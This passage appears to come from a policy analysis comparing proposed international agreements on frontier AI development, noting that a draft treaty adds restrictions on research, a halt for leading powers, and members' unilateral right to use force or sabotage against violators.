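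The draft agreement also belongs mainly to the enforcement model, which included bans and moratoria from the beginning. But it goes further by restricting research as well as training, and by applying an open-ended halt to the leading powers themselves. The largest departure is that any member with credible evidence could use force without the Council's permission, and the others would promise not to retaliate. The September list included force only where an institution such as the Security Council authorised it.

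The earlier lists already included most of the basic models, so the claim that these designs fill a gap is much stronger when it is about detail. The coalition proposal specifies who would own and control a joint project, and the draft agreement specifies who would inspect a suspicious site and how soon. Neither list included a treaty that gives each member its own right to sabotage a violator. Such a treaty combines two approaches that the surveys had kept separate.
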